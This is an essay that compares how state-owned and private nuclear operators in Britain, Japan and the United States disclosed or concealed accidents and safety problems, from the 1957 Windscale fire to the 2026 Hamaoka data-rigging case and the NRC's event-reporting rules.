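Windscale had two reactors, then called piles. Each was a large block of graphite with horizontal channels that held sealed aluminum cans of uranium. Fans blew two tons of air a second through the channels to cool the uranium, and the air went straight up a chimney more than 400 feet high. If the fuel caught fire, the smoke would go up the chimney too.

In 1947 the physicist Terence Price calculated what a fire would release, and the chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, according to a history of the accident in Nuclear Engineering International. Price raised the concern with more senior people, and it reached John Cockcroft, director of the state's research laboratory at Harwell, who came to agree that the chimneys needed filters. The chimneys were already going up, so builders had to put the filters on top, and skeptics called them Cockcroft's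 follies. During the 1957 fire, the filters caught much of the radioactivity. A state operator with no outside regulator could evidently act on a warning, at least when it reached someone with enough authority.

Neutrons knock the carbon atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy, that can escape suddenly as heat. Windscale's staff released it by heating the pile from time to time. This was a tricky operation, and the written instructions for it were a memo of less than a hundred words. The designers had planned the piles before anyone in Britain understood Wigner energy, and there were too few instruments to show what was happening inside.

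The staff began one of these energy releases in Pile No. 1 on 7 October 1957, and heated the pile a second time the next day because some of the graphite still seemed to hold energy. At 16:30 on 10 October they looked inside and saw red-hot fuel. About 120 channels were burning. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, watched from the top of the pile through the night. Carbon dioxide did little to stop the fire. On the morning of 11 October the staff turned on fire hoses, knowing that water might create an explosive gas, and the fire went out after Tuohy switched off the fans.

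The pile was also making tritium for Britain's hydrogen bomb, which it wasn't designed to do. Daxue Sun, an engineer at the site (now called Sellafield), writes that scientists had warned of disaster but that there was "nobody to say no" to the bomb program's timetable. Price's experience suggests that "nobody" is a slight exaggeration, but by the mid-1950s an objection meant delaying something the prime minister wanted.

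### Who heard, and when

The fire released about 20,000 curies of iodine-131. Cows that eat contaminated grass pass this radioactive iodine into their milk. It then collects in the thyroids of people who drink the milk, and is most dangerous to children. In 1988 a British government report estimated that the whole release would probably cause about 100 cancer deaths over several decades. A 2024 study of people born in Cumbria in the 1950s found no increase in thyroid cancer from the fire.

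| Date | Who learned | What they learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 October 1957, 16:30 | Windscale staff | Fuel in the pile was red-hot |
| 11 October, 13:00 | The public | The Authority's first statement |
| 12 October, evening | Nearby farmers | They could not sell their milk |
| 15 October | Farmers over 200 square miles | The milk ban now covered them |
| 29 October | Parliament | The inquiry had reported, and a statement would follow |
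| 8 November | Parliament and the public | A shortened account, in a white paper |
| July 1958 | Parliament and the public | The final technical review |
| January 1988 | The public | The inquiry's full report |

The first two times, which are twenty and a half hours apart, come from a minister's answer in Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. Frank Anderson, the local Labour MP, asked why the warning had taken so long. Macmillan replied that the public and the schools were "not directly informed at the time" because radioactivity in the air and on the ground had never come near a level that might put people at risk (Hansard, 1957). His answer did not mention milk, and no one could have known on the first night how much radioactivity the fire would release. Tuohy, called in from home, had told his wife and children to stay indoors with the windows shut.

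In *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation*, Batten (2011) reconstructs from the archives how the plant's own staff initiated the milk ban. On 12 October the health physics manager reported high levels of iodine in local milk. No official limit existed, so the plant's health physicists agreed on 0.1 microcuries per liter. Samples from Seascale, the nearest village, had eight times that. Gethin Davey, the general manager, stopped the milk that day, and that night police and staff of the Milk Marketing Board, which handled farmers' sales, woke farmers to tell them.

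The milk ban began with 17 farms and grew to about 600 within three days. It ended on 29 October for most farms, but some near the coast had to wait until 23 November. More than three million liters of milk went to waste. Batten says that farmers received £50,000 for it, while Nuclear Engineering International reports £60,000.

Accounts of the local mood differ. Lorna Arnold, the Authority's official historian, told the journalist Wendy Barnaby that Davey had been explaining the works at local meetings for years, so people trusted him when he explained the fire (Barnaby (1998), in *No stranger to fall-out*). Batten describes a much angrier meeting in Gosforth on 24 October, where farmers worried that their cattle and land had lost their value. Both could be true, since the farmers had the most to lose. National newspapers had reported a "mishap" with very small levels of radiation.

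Officials were less willing to listen to the farmers once they asked about money. The Authority would pay for milk but resisted other claims, such as those for falling livestock prices or the infertility that some farmers blamed on fallout. Before one meeting in November, the head of the Agriculture Ministry told regional officials to read out a prepared text on liability and refuse to explain it. Batten argues that farmers couldn't have found an expert witness, because the nuclear physicists worked for the Authority and would have risked their careers by testifying. Private business didn't want publicity either. Rowntree, the chocolate maker, claimed for contaminated ingredients and asked to dispose of them "as discreetly as possible" to protect its name.

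### Penney's report and Macmillan's version

On 15 October the Authority appointed William Penney to investigate. Penney ran Britain's bomb design group, which was Windscale's customer. The other members were the deputy director of Harwell and two professors who advised the Authority on engineering. None belonged to the division that ran Windscale, but all had ties to the Authority. When an MP asked for a completely independent committee, Macmillan said in Hansard (1957) that "all the people who really are the experts in this" worked under the Authority in one way or another. A government that owns an entire field may also employ nearly everyone competent to check it, a drawback of state ownership that the general arguments tend to miss.

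They still wrote a tough report. They interviewed 37 people at Windscale between 17 and 25 October and examined 73 exhibits, according to the abstract of the reprinted *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. Penney concluded that the staff had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly, probably bursting at least one can of uranium, which then caught fire. He praised their response to the fire but strongly criticized the Authority's equipment and organization. Decades later, Arnold concluded that the exact cause was still unclear.

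The Authority wanted the government to publish all of it. Macmillan refused, although he thought Penney had written with "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness."

Macmillan opposed publishing Penney's report because he feared that its criticism would damage public confidence in the nuclear program. He also wanted American help with nuclear weapons, which an act of Congress had cut off in 1946. He had met President Eisenhower in Washington from 23 to 25 October, and the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* lists the exchange of nuclear weapons information among the subjects they discussed. Eisenhower was ready to ask Congress to change the law. Penney didn't report until 26 October, so nobody could have told the Americans his conclusions during the talks. According to Sun, Macmillan wrote that publication might "put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree", and recalled every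 copy. Arnold found Macmillan's own copy in the files. He had annotated every page in red, although his secretary had advised him that the report was too technical to bother with.

The white paper of 8 November contained a simpler version of the report by Penney's committee, which the committee had prepared itself, a separate Medical Research Council committee's comments on the health risks, and an annex explaining why the new power stations couldn't have the same accident. It summarized Penney's findings on the cause accurately. But in the introduction Macmillan attributed the fire partly to poor instruments and partly to faults of judgment by staff he didn't name. He told MPs that there were "deficiencies in organisation", which the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck would investigate.

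Reporters looked for culprits and named at least one person who hadn't been there. The staff's union leader asked Macmillan to prevent a complete breakdown of staff relations at Windscale and alleged that the public had been misled, because nobody had yet found the main cause (The Press' *Accident at Windscale* (1957)). Arnold thinks the government treated the staff unfairly, since the plant's deficiencies had made the fire an accident waiting to happen. While she was writing her book about it, a well-known man she wouldn't name pressed her to remove that part. The Soviet delegation in Vienna also focused on the control room and left out awkward facts about the operators' superiors.

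Military secrecy may have affected health information too. The fire released polonium-210, which the pile was making for weapons. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Recklessness and deceit in Britain's nuclear industry*, radiation health officials didn't hear of the release until 1983 because the news would have revealed how Britain made its hydrogen bomb. But a minister told MPs that Authority scientists had mentioned polonium in two papers in 1958, one of them in *Nature* (Hansard, 1988). The Authority had not made sure that the people who needed this information noticed it, and government estimates of the fire's cancer toll left polonium out until 1983.

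Britain disclosed the fire far faster than the Soviet Union disclosed the Kyshtym explosion of two weeks earlier. The British public heard of it within a day, farmers heard about their milk within about two days of the fire's discovery, and the government published an account within a month. Soviet villagers buried their harvest without being given an official reason, and their government took nearly 32 years to admit the accident. The gap in completeness is smaller, because Penney's full report stayed closed for thirty years. A complete cover-up would also have been much harder for the British government, because Windscale's neighbors sold milk to ordinary customers, while Mayak stood beside a closed city.

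### Was Macmillan right to withhold it?

There is a reasonable case that Macmillan was right to withhold Penney's full report. Penney was writing for the Authority's managers, who needed blunt criticism, and engineers may be less frank with an investigator if they expect to read their words in a newspaper. People near Windscale needed to know whether the milk was safe and whether the smoke had hurt them, and the white paper covered both. In return for some discretion, Britain regained access to American weapons research under an agreement of July 1958 that is still in force. Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, later defended the government's record on similar lines, saying in Hansard (1988) that the newly opened files contained nothing about the causes or effects of the fire that wasn't already public.

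Security was also a real concern, since Penney had discussed the cartridges in which the pile made tritium. MPs accepted this. Hugh Gaitskell, the opposition leader, urged Macmillan to consider publishing the report or holding an independent inquiry, but he agreed that the government could withhold whatever had to stay secret for security reasons (Hansard (1957)).

Macmillan's decision fails Gaitskell's test. He could have cut the passages on weapons and printed the criticism, but the criticism was what worried him. He kept the report even from Christopher Hinton, who had built Windscale and had an obvious use for the lessons because he now headed the state electricity company that was to run Britain's nuclear power stations. Congress was deciding whether to share nuclear secrets with Britain, so how carefully Britain ran its plants was relevant to that decision. It also isn't clear that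 the secrecy was necessary. Arnold credits the agreement mostly to Britain's success with the hydrogen bomb. But Macmillan couldn't have been sure of that success when he made his decision, because the first full megaton test took place on the day the white paper came out.

### What pressure achieved

Davey imposed the milk ban before there was much public reaction, so public pressure doesn't explain it, but it probably explains much of what followed. MPs of both main parties questioned Macmillan on 29 October, and he promised a full statement. On 8 November he said only that he would consider publishing Fleck's reports, but the government published three more white papers within a year of the fire.

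This kind of pressure works only on accidents that people know about. Lord Hailsham, who had been a minister in 1957, argued in Hansard (1989) that the government couldn't have destroyed so much milk without full publicity. He meant this as a defense, but it suggests why a leak of radioactive strontium from Windscale earlier in 1957 got so little attention. Lord Hatch, citing Macmillan's papers, said the leak had contaminated over 800 farms while the public went on drinking the milk. The minister who replied confirmed an unplanned release but not the number of farms, and said the release had been reported before Macmillan's papers became public.

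The most lasting result of the fire was the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, set up by 1960 to license and inspect nuclear sites. Ronald Gausden, who had been in charge of the pile when the fire broke out, was one of its first inspectors and became chief inspector in 1976. But Parliament exempted the Atomic Energy Authority from the licensing law it passed in 1959, so the inspectorate at first had no licensing power over the operator whose accident had prompted its creation. Most of the Windscale works came under license only in 1971, when they passed to a new state-owned company, British Nuclear Fuels. The Authority's remaining sites followed in 1990, and the bomb factory at Aldermaston in 1997.

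## Japan's state-run and private reactor operators

Japan is a simpler case than the Soviet and British accidents, which happened under different political systems and involved plants that made material for bombs. In Japan, a state corporation and private utilities ran reactors at the same time. They operated under the same nuclear law, the same newspapers covered them, and none of them worked for the military. The state corporation, the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), built reactors and fuel plants that were too experimental for the utilities. The largest utility, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had 17 reactors.

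In the 1990s, Japan's state-run and private reactor operators both answered to officials who wanted them to succeed. The Science and Technology Agency sponsored the state-run PNC and also oversaw its safety. The industry ministry promoted nuclear power and also inspected the private utilities' reactors. TEPCO's inspectors were at least outside the company's chain of command, but they worked for a ministry whose energy policy depended on TEPCO's plants.

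### The Monju video

Monju, on the Sea of Japan coast, was a prototype fast breeder reactor, designed to produce more plutonium fuel than it used. It was cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. Sodium carries heat very well but burns in air. According to Iino, in *Fire by Sodium Coolant Leak at Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, Monju*, the reactor was at 40 percent power when sodium began leaking at 19:47 on 8 December 1995. According to The Japan Times' *Monju touts safety campaign in restart bid* (2000), vibration had broken a thermometer inside a pipe, and nearly 640 kilograms of sodium escaped and caught fire. The leak was in a secondary loop, where the sodium isn't radioactive, and nobody was hurt.

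Control room staff at Monju took 90 minutes to decide to shut the reactor down. Investigators for Fukui prefecture, where Monju stands, found that the manual didn't give the duty director the authority to stop the reactor, and that the gauges measuring the leak were in a different room from the alarms (interim report, summarized by WISE, an antinuclear information service). PNC then waited nearly an hour after the shutdown to tell the prefecture. *Monju (CIS:GO JAPAN)* (Wein, 1995), an archive of news reports from that week, includes the governor's complaint that even the later reports "were insufficient."

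PNC staff filmed the damaged room at 2 a.m. on 9 December. A copy had reached head office by 9:30 that evening, and employees watched it there, according to an account of a later court hearing in Global Voices' *Japan* (2008). The public saw a one-minute tape. On 20 December it emerged that PNC had cut the tape from two originals, four and ten minutes long, and the plant's deputy head admitted at a press conference that the original had seemed too shocking to release. The original showed badly damaged pipes and ducts and a great deal of sodium, according to *Fast breeder accident covered up* in the activist weekly *Green Left*.

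Head office had pictures about 26 hours after the leak began, and the public learned of the editing eleven days after that. PNC had no shareholders to alarm, but local opposition had already delayed its program, the reactor had first started up only the year before, and its budget depended on continued political support.

The sodium leak was minor by nuclear standards. Japan rated it 1 on the international scale, which runs up to 7. Officials raised the rating from 0 partly because of deficiencies in safety culture, according to the event report reproduced by the Laka Foundation. The cover-up did more damage than the leak. In 1997, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission blamed PNC for "a loss of public faith", citing doctored videos and incomplete reports, according to Physics Today (1999).

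### Tokai, and three names for one operator

By then PNC had done the same at its reprocessing works in Tokai, north of Tokyo. A small plant there mixed radioactive wastewater with molten bitumen, boiled off the water and poured the mixture into drums (Iino, *Fire and Explosion at Bituminization Demonstration Facility in 1997*). At around 10:00 on 11 March 1997, a fire broke out in the plant. Workers sprayed it and thought they had put it out. At about 20:14 an explosion blew off the building's windows and doorway shutters, according to WISE's *Explosion at PNC Tokai reprocessing plant* (1997), published three days later.

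PNC told the government that its workers had checked that the fire was out, but they had not. This was a serious lie, because there was an explosion ten hours later and the obvious question was whether anyone had checked. In December prosecutors indicted PNC and two of its officials for filing a false report, a crime in Japan. The two men faced fines of at most ¥200,000 (about $1,600) each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Officials rated the accident level 3, adding a level partly because PNC hadn't made enough use of lessons from a similar earlier accident (Laka Foundation). PNC had evidently failed to share information internally as well, since its plant could have learned from the earlier accident without any help from the public.

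The government reorganized PNC in 1998 as the Japan Nuclear Cycle Development Institute, which dropped some projects but kept Monju and Tokai. In 2005 the government merged the institute with another state laboratory to form the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. The agency restarted Monju in May 2010, more than fourteen years after the leak. That August, a three-ton fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel.

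In 2012, it came out that the agency's staff had missed inspections on nearly 10,000 pieces of equipment at Monju. The following May, Japan's new nuclear regulator barred the agency from preparing another restart. More lapses followed, and in November 2015 the regulator advised the science minister to find a different operator. No credible candidate appeared, and in December 2016 the government decided to scrap the reactor.

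Missing an inspection is different from hiding its result, but the effect on oversight is similar, because a crack that nobody looks for never appears in a report. Konisky and Teodoro found this kind of failure more often at public water utilities than at private ones. Two reorganizations had changed the operator's name and management structure, but the state still owned the plant, and on this evidence the changes did little to improve its practices.

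### TEPCO's two sets of reports

On 29 August 2002 TEPCO admitted that it might have falsified inspection records in 29 cases at 13 of its 17 reactors. Nine of the cases concerned cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel, directs the cooling water and keeps the fuel lined up with the control rods. Cracked shrouds had turned up in several other countries in the 1990s, and many of the cracks were harmless.

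Japan, however, had no standard for how much cracking a working reactor could tolerate, though other Western-style programs had adopted one early on. Toshiaki Enomoto, a TEPCO vice president who resigned over the affair, said public hostility to nuclear power had prevented Japan from adopting one. *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* (2002), from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Tokyo group that opposes nuclear power, quotes his explanation without much sympathy, but it is probably true. If no crack is officially acceptable, an engineer who reports a trivial one risks shutting down the plant, which discourages reporting.

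TEPCO's methods come from its own list, TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*, which found misconduct in 16 of the 29 cases:

- The American company General Electric (GE) carried out many of the inspections and recorded signs of cracks in English. TEPCO's Japanese versions left them out.
- In 1998 inspectors came to look into an anonymous tip about one of the shrouds. TEPCO asked for the cracks to disappear from the English report too, so that the two versions matched. The old shroud was waiting for disposal, and a metal plate at the base of its stand kept the cracks out of the inspectors' sight.
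- At another reactor, staff clamped a cracked cooling pipe and painted the clamps black so that nobody would notice them.

TEPCO's engineers and their contractor shared information freely enough with each other but hid it from the ministry. A second set of reports, written in another language, made this easy.

Kei Sugaoka, a nuclear inspector who had worked for GE, broke this arrangement. On 3 July 2000 the ministry received a letter, with the informant's real name and address, about hidden cracks at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The ministry telephoned TEPCO the next day and asked it to check. TEPCO couldn't confirm the problem, and inspectors who visited in September didn't find it. Some sources told the trade publication Modern Power Systems that TEPCO had by then destroyed records and repaired the equipment (*More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*).

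On 25 December the ministry asked TEPCO again, this time in writing, and enclosed papers from the informant. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) cites unnamed sources who said the papers included a signature and notes of conversations that gave the informant's name. The government still said in 2002 that it had put protecting the informant first. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* confirms the telephone call and the December request but doesn't mention a name. Sugaoka had already lost the job for another reason, so an employer could no longer do much to retaliate.

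The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which took over inspections inside the ministry in 2001, spent the next year and a half exchanging letters with TEPCO. It never formally ordered new inspections, which, as NS Energy pointed out, would have made the matter public. In May 2002, GE told TEPCO about 24 more doubtful cases. The public learned of the matter nearly 26 months after the informant's letter. The agency explained that it had needed time to protect the informant and hadn't known whether it had the right to investigate. The Christmas Day package makes the first explanation look weak. The second is more believable, but worse, because it suggests that the inspectors had never expected to need that power.

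TEPCO's chairman, president, a vice president and two senior advisers announced their resignations over the affair within days. At the end of September, news broke that TEPCO and Hitachi staff had rigged an airtightness test at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 by pumping extra air into the containment, the shell meant to hold radioactivity in after an accident. About ten employees admitted it, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002), and the government closed the unit for a year. TEPCO also had to stop its other reactors for checks, and the Tokyo region came close to a power shortage in the summer of 2003 (Hanaoka, in *東電虚偽記載事件にみる原子力発電の社会的な受容*). *Survey on Nuclear Capacity Factor and Related Troubles* (2020), from ERIA, a research institute for Southeast and East Asia, attributes a sharp drop in Japan's reactor output in 2003 to TEPCO's falsification. Two prefectures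 also withdrew their consent to TEPCO's use of plutonium fuel.

The punishment of individuals was lighter. The departing chairman and president received advisory posts at TEPCO, and some demoted executives later took jobs at companies that did business with it, according to a 2011 New York Times report reposted by Subrealism as *Culture of complicity* (2011).

Within weeks, concealed cracks came to light at reactors belonging to several utilities besides TEPCO, including those at Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant. Misleading inspection reports also surfaced that year at Davis-Besse, a private plant in Ohio. In 2007 TEPCO admitted to more falsification that it had not disclosed earlier, including a faked test in 1992, when a pump in an emergency cooling system failed during a government inspection. The company was likely to escape punishment because the three-year time limit had run out (Associated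 Press' *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N plants*).

### What the Fukushima inquiry found

An earthquake and tsunami cut the power to Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry, which was new for Japan. The inquiry's ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers, two doctors and a resident of the area, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Their report, the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, came out in July 2012.

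The commission concluded that the relationship between TEPCO and the safety agency amounted to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it polices. Among its evidence:

1. TEPCO and the agency had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all power. The agency knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it and gave no specific instructions.
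2. In the early 1990s the government's nuclear safety advisers considered making plants prepare for a long power failure. They ended up asking the utilities to help write the explanation of why this was unnecessary.
3. TEPCO resisted new rules because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

The threat of lawsuits can discourage a private company from adopting a stricter safety standard, because a plaintiff can then question whether the old one was adequate. This complicates the argument that private owners are more open because people can sue them.

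Money probably helped the relationship too. A government report showed that at least 87 percent of the executives at TEPCO and eight other utilities gave money to the ruling party in 2001, in suspiciously uniform amounts for each rank. TEPCO said these were personal gifts, but a former director told The Japan Times that they were in effect a corporate donation.

Still, "capture" may overstate TEPCO's influence, since it implies that the company made a public-spirited regulator serve its interests. The commission also stressed that the safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and that its officials had committed themselves to the belief that the plants were safe. Such a ministry would have needed little pressure from TEPCO to favor the industry. A state takeover might relieve the pressure on the regulator if it came mostly from the company, but not if it came from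 the government's own energy policy.

Japan came close to testing whether state ownership makes a reactor operator more open when the government took a majority of TEPCO's voting shares in July 2012, to keep the company from collapsing under compensation claims. In February 2015 TEPCO admitted that it had known for about ten months that contaminated rainwater was draining from the Fukushima site into the sea and hadn't told the public. This is weak evidence, since it is one episode at a wrecked plant with many of the same staff, but state control clearly didn't stop TEPCO from withholding safety information.

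### A new regulator, and Hamaoka

Parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. The NRA sits under the environment ministry, which does not promote the nuclear industry, and parliament must approve its commissioners. It has been tougher than its predecessors on both state-run and private operators. It pushed the state's agency out of running the Monju reactor, and in 2024 it rejected a reactor restart for the first time, at a plant whose private owner had rewritten geological data during the review.

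It didn't catch data fraud by Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, which applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, where planners expect a huge offshore earthquake. Chubu had to show how strongly an earthquake might shake the plant. Engineers simulate this many times because the result varies with the assumptions. Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains that its staff instead picked the wave they wanted and then chose 19 others to make it the closest to the average. Suppose honest runs ranged from 600 to 1,200 on some scale of shaking. An engineer who wanted 700 only had to keep 19 others that averaged about 700, and the paperwork would look fine.

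Chubu disclosed the problem in January 2026. In September a committee of outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. It concluded that the practice had begun by 2012 and blamed pressure from senior managers over the slow restart. Senior management had dismissed whistleblowers who raised the problem in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) cites a source who said the rigging may have begun after an earthquake in 2009 shook one reactor beyond its design limits. If so, it began before Fukushima and the stricter rules that Chubu was supposedly struggling to meet.

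Chubu's president and chairman resigned and the company withdrew its applications while the government was speeding up restarts elsewhere (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors*). In November, Chubu asked a former president to return half of six months' pay and a former head of nuclear civil engineering to return half of two years' salary (Jiji Press, 2026, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*). According to Xinhua, the NRA's staff have reportedly put the case in the most serious of their four categories, and officials expected to penalize the company before the end of 2026 (张, 2026, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*).

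The NRA, an independent regulator, therefore spent more than a decade reviewing an application based on rigged figures, partly because it checked the utility's calculations without running its own. In November 2026 a Communist member of parliament, Kotaro Tatsumi, urged the NRA to run its own in future, and it declined (Shimbun Akahata's *規制委が独自解析を* (2026)). A week later Tatsumi accused NRA staff of using AI to alter documents about Hamaoka that they had given him, and they apologized (Shimbun Akahata's *公文書をＡＩで改変* (2026)). Shimbun Akahata is the newspaper of Tatsumi's party and had a strong motive to play this up, but the exchange took place in a parliamentary committee.

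Nothing comparable to Chubu's rigging seems to have come to light at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence about the effect of state ownership, because the rigging stayed hidden for more than a decade.

### Did the owner make a difference?

| Case | Owner | What the operator hid | From whom | How long | How it came out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monju, 1995 | State | The extent of the damage | Public and prefecture | 12 days | A manager admitted it to the press |
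| Tokai, 1997 | State | That nobody had checked the fire was out | Government | Less than 9 months | Official investigation |
| TEPCO, 2002 | Private | Cracks and repairs | Ministry inspectors and public | Up to 13 years | A contractor's former inspector |
| Hamaoka, 2026 | Private | How it chose its earthquake data | Regulator and public | About 14 years | The company, years after staff warnings |

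The private operators kept their secrets far longer, but private ownership probably isn't the reason. A sodium fire or an explosion is hard to miss, and the prefecture starts asking questions the same night because its residents live nearby. Outsiders can't detect a crack inside a reactor or a choice among simulated earthquakes without seeing the files. A fair comparison of owners would need a crack that PNC hid or a fire at a TEPCO plant, and these cases include neither.

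Sanctions differed, but neither owner seems to have been treated consistently better. The state operator faced criminal charges but only trivial fines, while TEPCO's false inspection records seem to have led to no prosecution. TEPCO and Chubu lost their leaders, and TEPCO lost a great deal of electricity output. Monju stood idle for fourteen years after the leak, which was in some ways a heavier penalty, but taxpayers bore the cost and no manager had a profit to lose. This fits Konisky and Teodoro's argument that penalties lose their force when the violator is the government.

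The clearest difference is what a regulator can do when it has lost confidence in an operator. The NRA could block a restart at Monju just as it could at a private plant, but to replace Monju's operator it had to ask the science minister, whose ministry was responsible for that operator. The government took more than a year to decide, and the state's agency still has the job of dismantling the reactor.

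Heavier penalties might not have helped much with private operators. Chubu's plant had featured in the 2002 scandal, and its managers had watched TEPCO lose its leaders and much of its output. By 2012 at the latest, Chubu's staff were rigging earthquake data. They had reason to think they would get away with it, because inspectors had needed an insider to find TEPCO's cracks and Chubu's managers could ignore insiders at their own company.

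## American power plants: private and public owners under the same rules

Japan's state-run and private operators both answered to ministries that wanted them to succeed. The United States also has both kinds of operator, but they answer to the NRC, whose job doesn't include promoting nuclear power. The largest public operator is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), with seven reactors. The reporting rules that both now follow grew out of an accident at a private plant, so this section covers the private plants first.

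### A stuck valve in Ohio

Davis-Besse stands on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. It has a pressurized-water reactor, the commonest kind, in which very high pressure stops the cooling water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve on top of it opens if the pressure climbs too far. On 24 September 1977 the valve opened and stuck, and the crew misread what happened next:

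1. Water and steam escaped through the valve, and the pressure fell.
2. At the lower pressure, water in the hottest parts of the system began to boil. Steam takes up far more room than water, so it pushed water up into the pressurizer.
3. The crew used the level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the reactor had. The level was rising, so they thought they had too much, and they turned off the emergency pumps that had started up to replace the loss.

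After about twenty minutes the operators worked out what was wrong and closed a second valve in the same pipe. The reactor had been running at 9 percent of full power, so there was little heat to remove, and the fuel survived.

Toledo Edison, the utility that ran the plant, reported the event, and both the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, investigated it. Two of the company's engineers saw the danger. Joseph Kelly proposed in November 1977 that the company send its customers new instructions. Bert Dunn, who managed its analysis of emergency cooling, wrote in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power would probably have uncovered the fuel and damaged it. Another department worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem and asked a colleague to settle the point, but the colleague hadn't answered by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

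Two people outside Babcock & Wilcox also raised concerns. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at TVA, which had ordered the company's reactors, worked out on paper that the pressurizer level could mislead a crew during a small leak. TVA sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in the spring of 1978, but the company issued no new instructions. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months trying to get his superiors to take Davis-Besse more seriously and finally went to two of the NRC's commissioners on 22 March 1979.

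Six days later, at four in the morning, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, which was running at nearly full power. A light on the control panel went out. The crew took this to mean the valve had shut, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to shut it. When the pressurizer level rose, they cut back the emergency pumps, as the Davis-Besse crew had done. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity. Dubin and Rothwell point out in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the partial meltdown showed that the public's losses from an accident could be smaller than the utility's.

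A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident. Blandford and May, in a paper for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argue that researchers should study minor incidents because they can foreshadow larger accidents. The Davis-Besse plant is a clear example.

Chernobyl's staff learned little from the Leningrad accident of 1975 because a ministry kept the files secret. No secrecy law protected the Davis-Besse report, and the plant's owner hadn't tried to hide it. Several people had understood the lesson, but it wasn't anyone's job to make sure that crews at other plants learned it. The case of the RBMK's control rods was similar in that respect, since their designers knew of the defect and wrote to the plants about it.

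Harold Hartman, a former control-room operator at Three Mile Island, said after the accident there that staff had falsified tests of how fast the reactor was losing water. Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1984 to using an inaccurate test method and didn't contest six other charges. It paid a $45,000 fine and put $1 million into a fund for emergency planning.

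The public got a confused account on the first day. That afternoon Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had first led the state to believe. The Kemeny commission found no systematic cover-up and attributed much of the confusion to company and NRC officials who didn't understand what was happening and had no plan for explaining it. That seems fair, since the crew had spent hours without realizing that the core was short of water.

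### What a plant must report

When the plant first tried to call the NRC that morning, it reached an answering service, because the regional office hadn't opened for the day. NRC's *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, a rule from 1980, relies on a dedicated telephone line from each plant to an operations center with a duty officer available around the clock. The deadlines in force in July 2026 were these:

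| Deadline | Examples of what starts the clock | Form of report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or departs from its license limits to deal with one | Telephone |
| 4 hours | The license limits force a shutdown; the protection system shuts down a running reactor; emergency cooling water goes into the reactor; the plant plans a press release about a safety matter | Telephone |
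| 8 hours | Staff find a serious weakness in a main safety barrier, or a fault that could have disabled a safety function; an ambulance takes a contaminated worker to hospital | Telephone |
| 60 days | Most of the events above, and operating in a way that the license limits prohibit | Written |

The Code of Federal Regulations sets the telephone deadlines in *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. During an event, the plant must also immediately report any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". That clause would have applied to Three Mile Island for most of the first morning of the accident.

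The written report is much more detailed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*, the plant must describe the event clearly enough for a reader who knows reactors in general but has never seen this one. It must give the cause of each failure if known, the maker and model number of each part that failed, how staff discovered the problem, any role human error played, what the plant will do to prevent a repeat, and a contact's name and telephone number. If a relief valve stuck open today as one did at Davis-Besse, the emergency pumps would start, the plant would telephone the NRC within four hours, and engineers anywhere could look up the valve's model number about two months later.

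The NRC posts most of the telephone reports on its website and keeps the written ones in a public database. In a note in *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*, the agency explains that the plants supplied the information and that it hasn't verified that the information amounts to a defect.

The rules deliberately leave some things out. A plant generally needn't report the failure of a single part of a safety system if a backup in the same system was working. The written report must mention similar earlier events only at the same plant, so someone else has to spot problems that several plants share. In 1979 the NRC set up an office to do this and chose Michelson, the TVA engineer, to run it.

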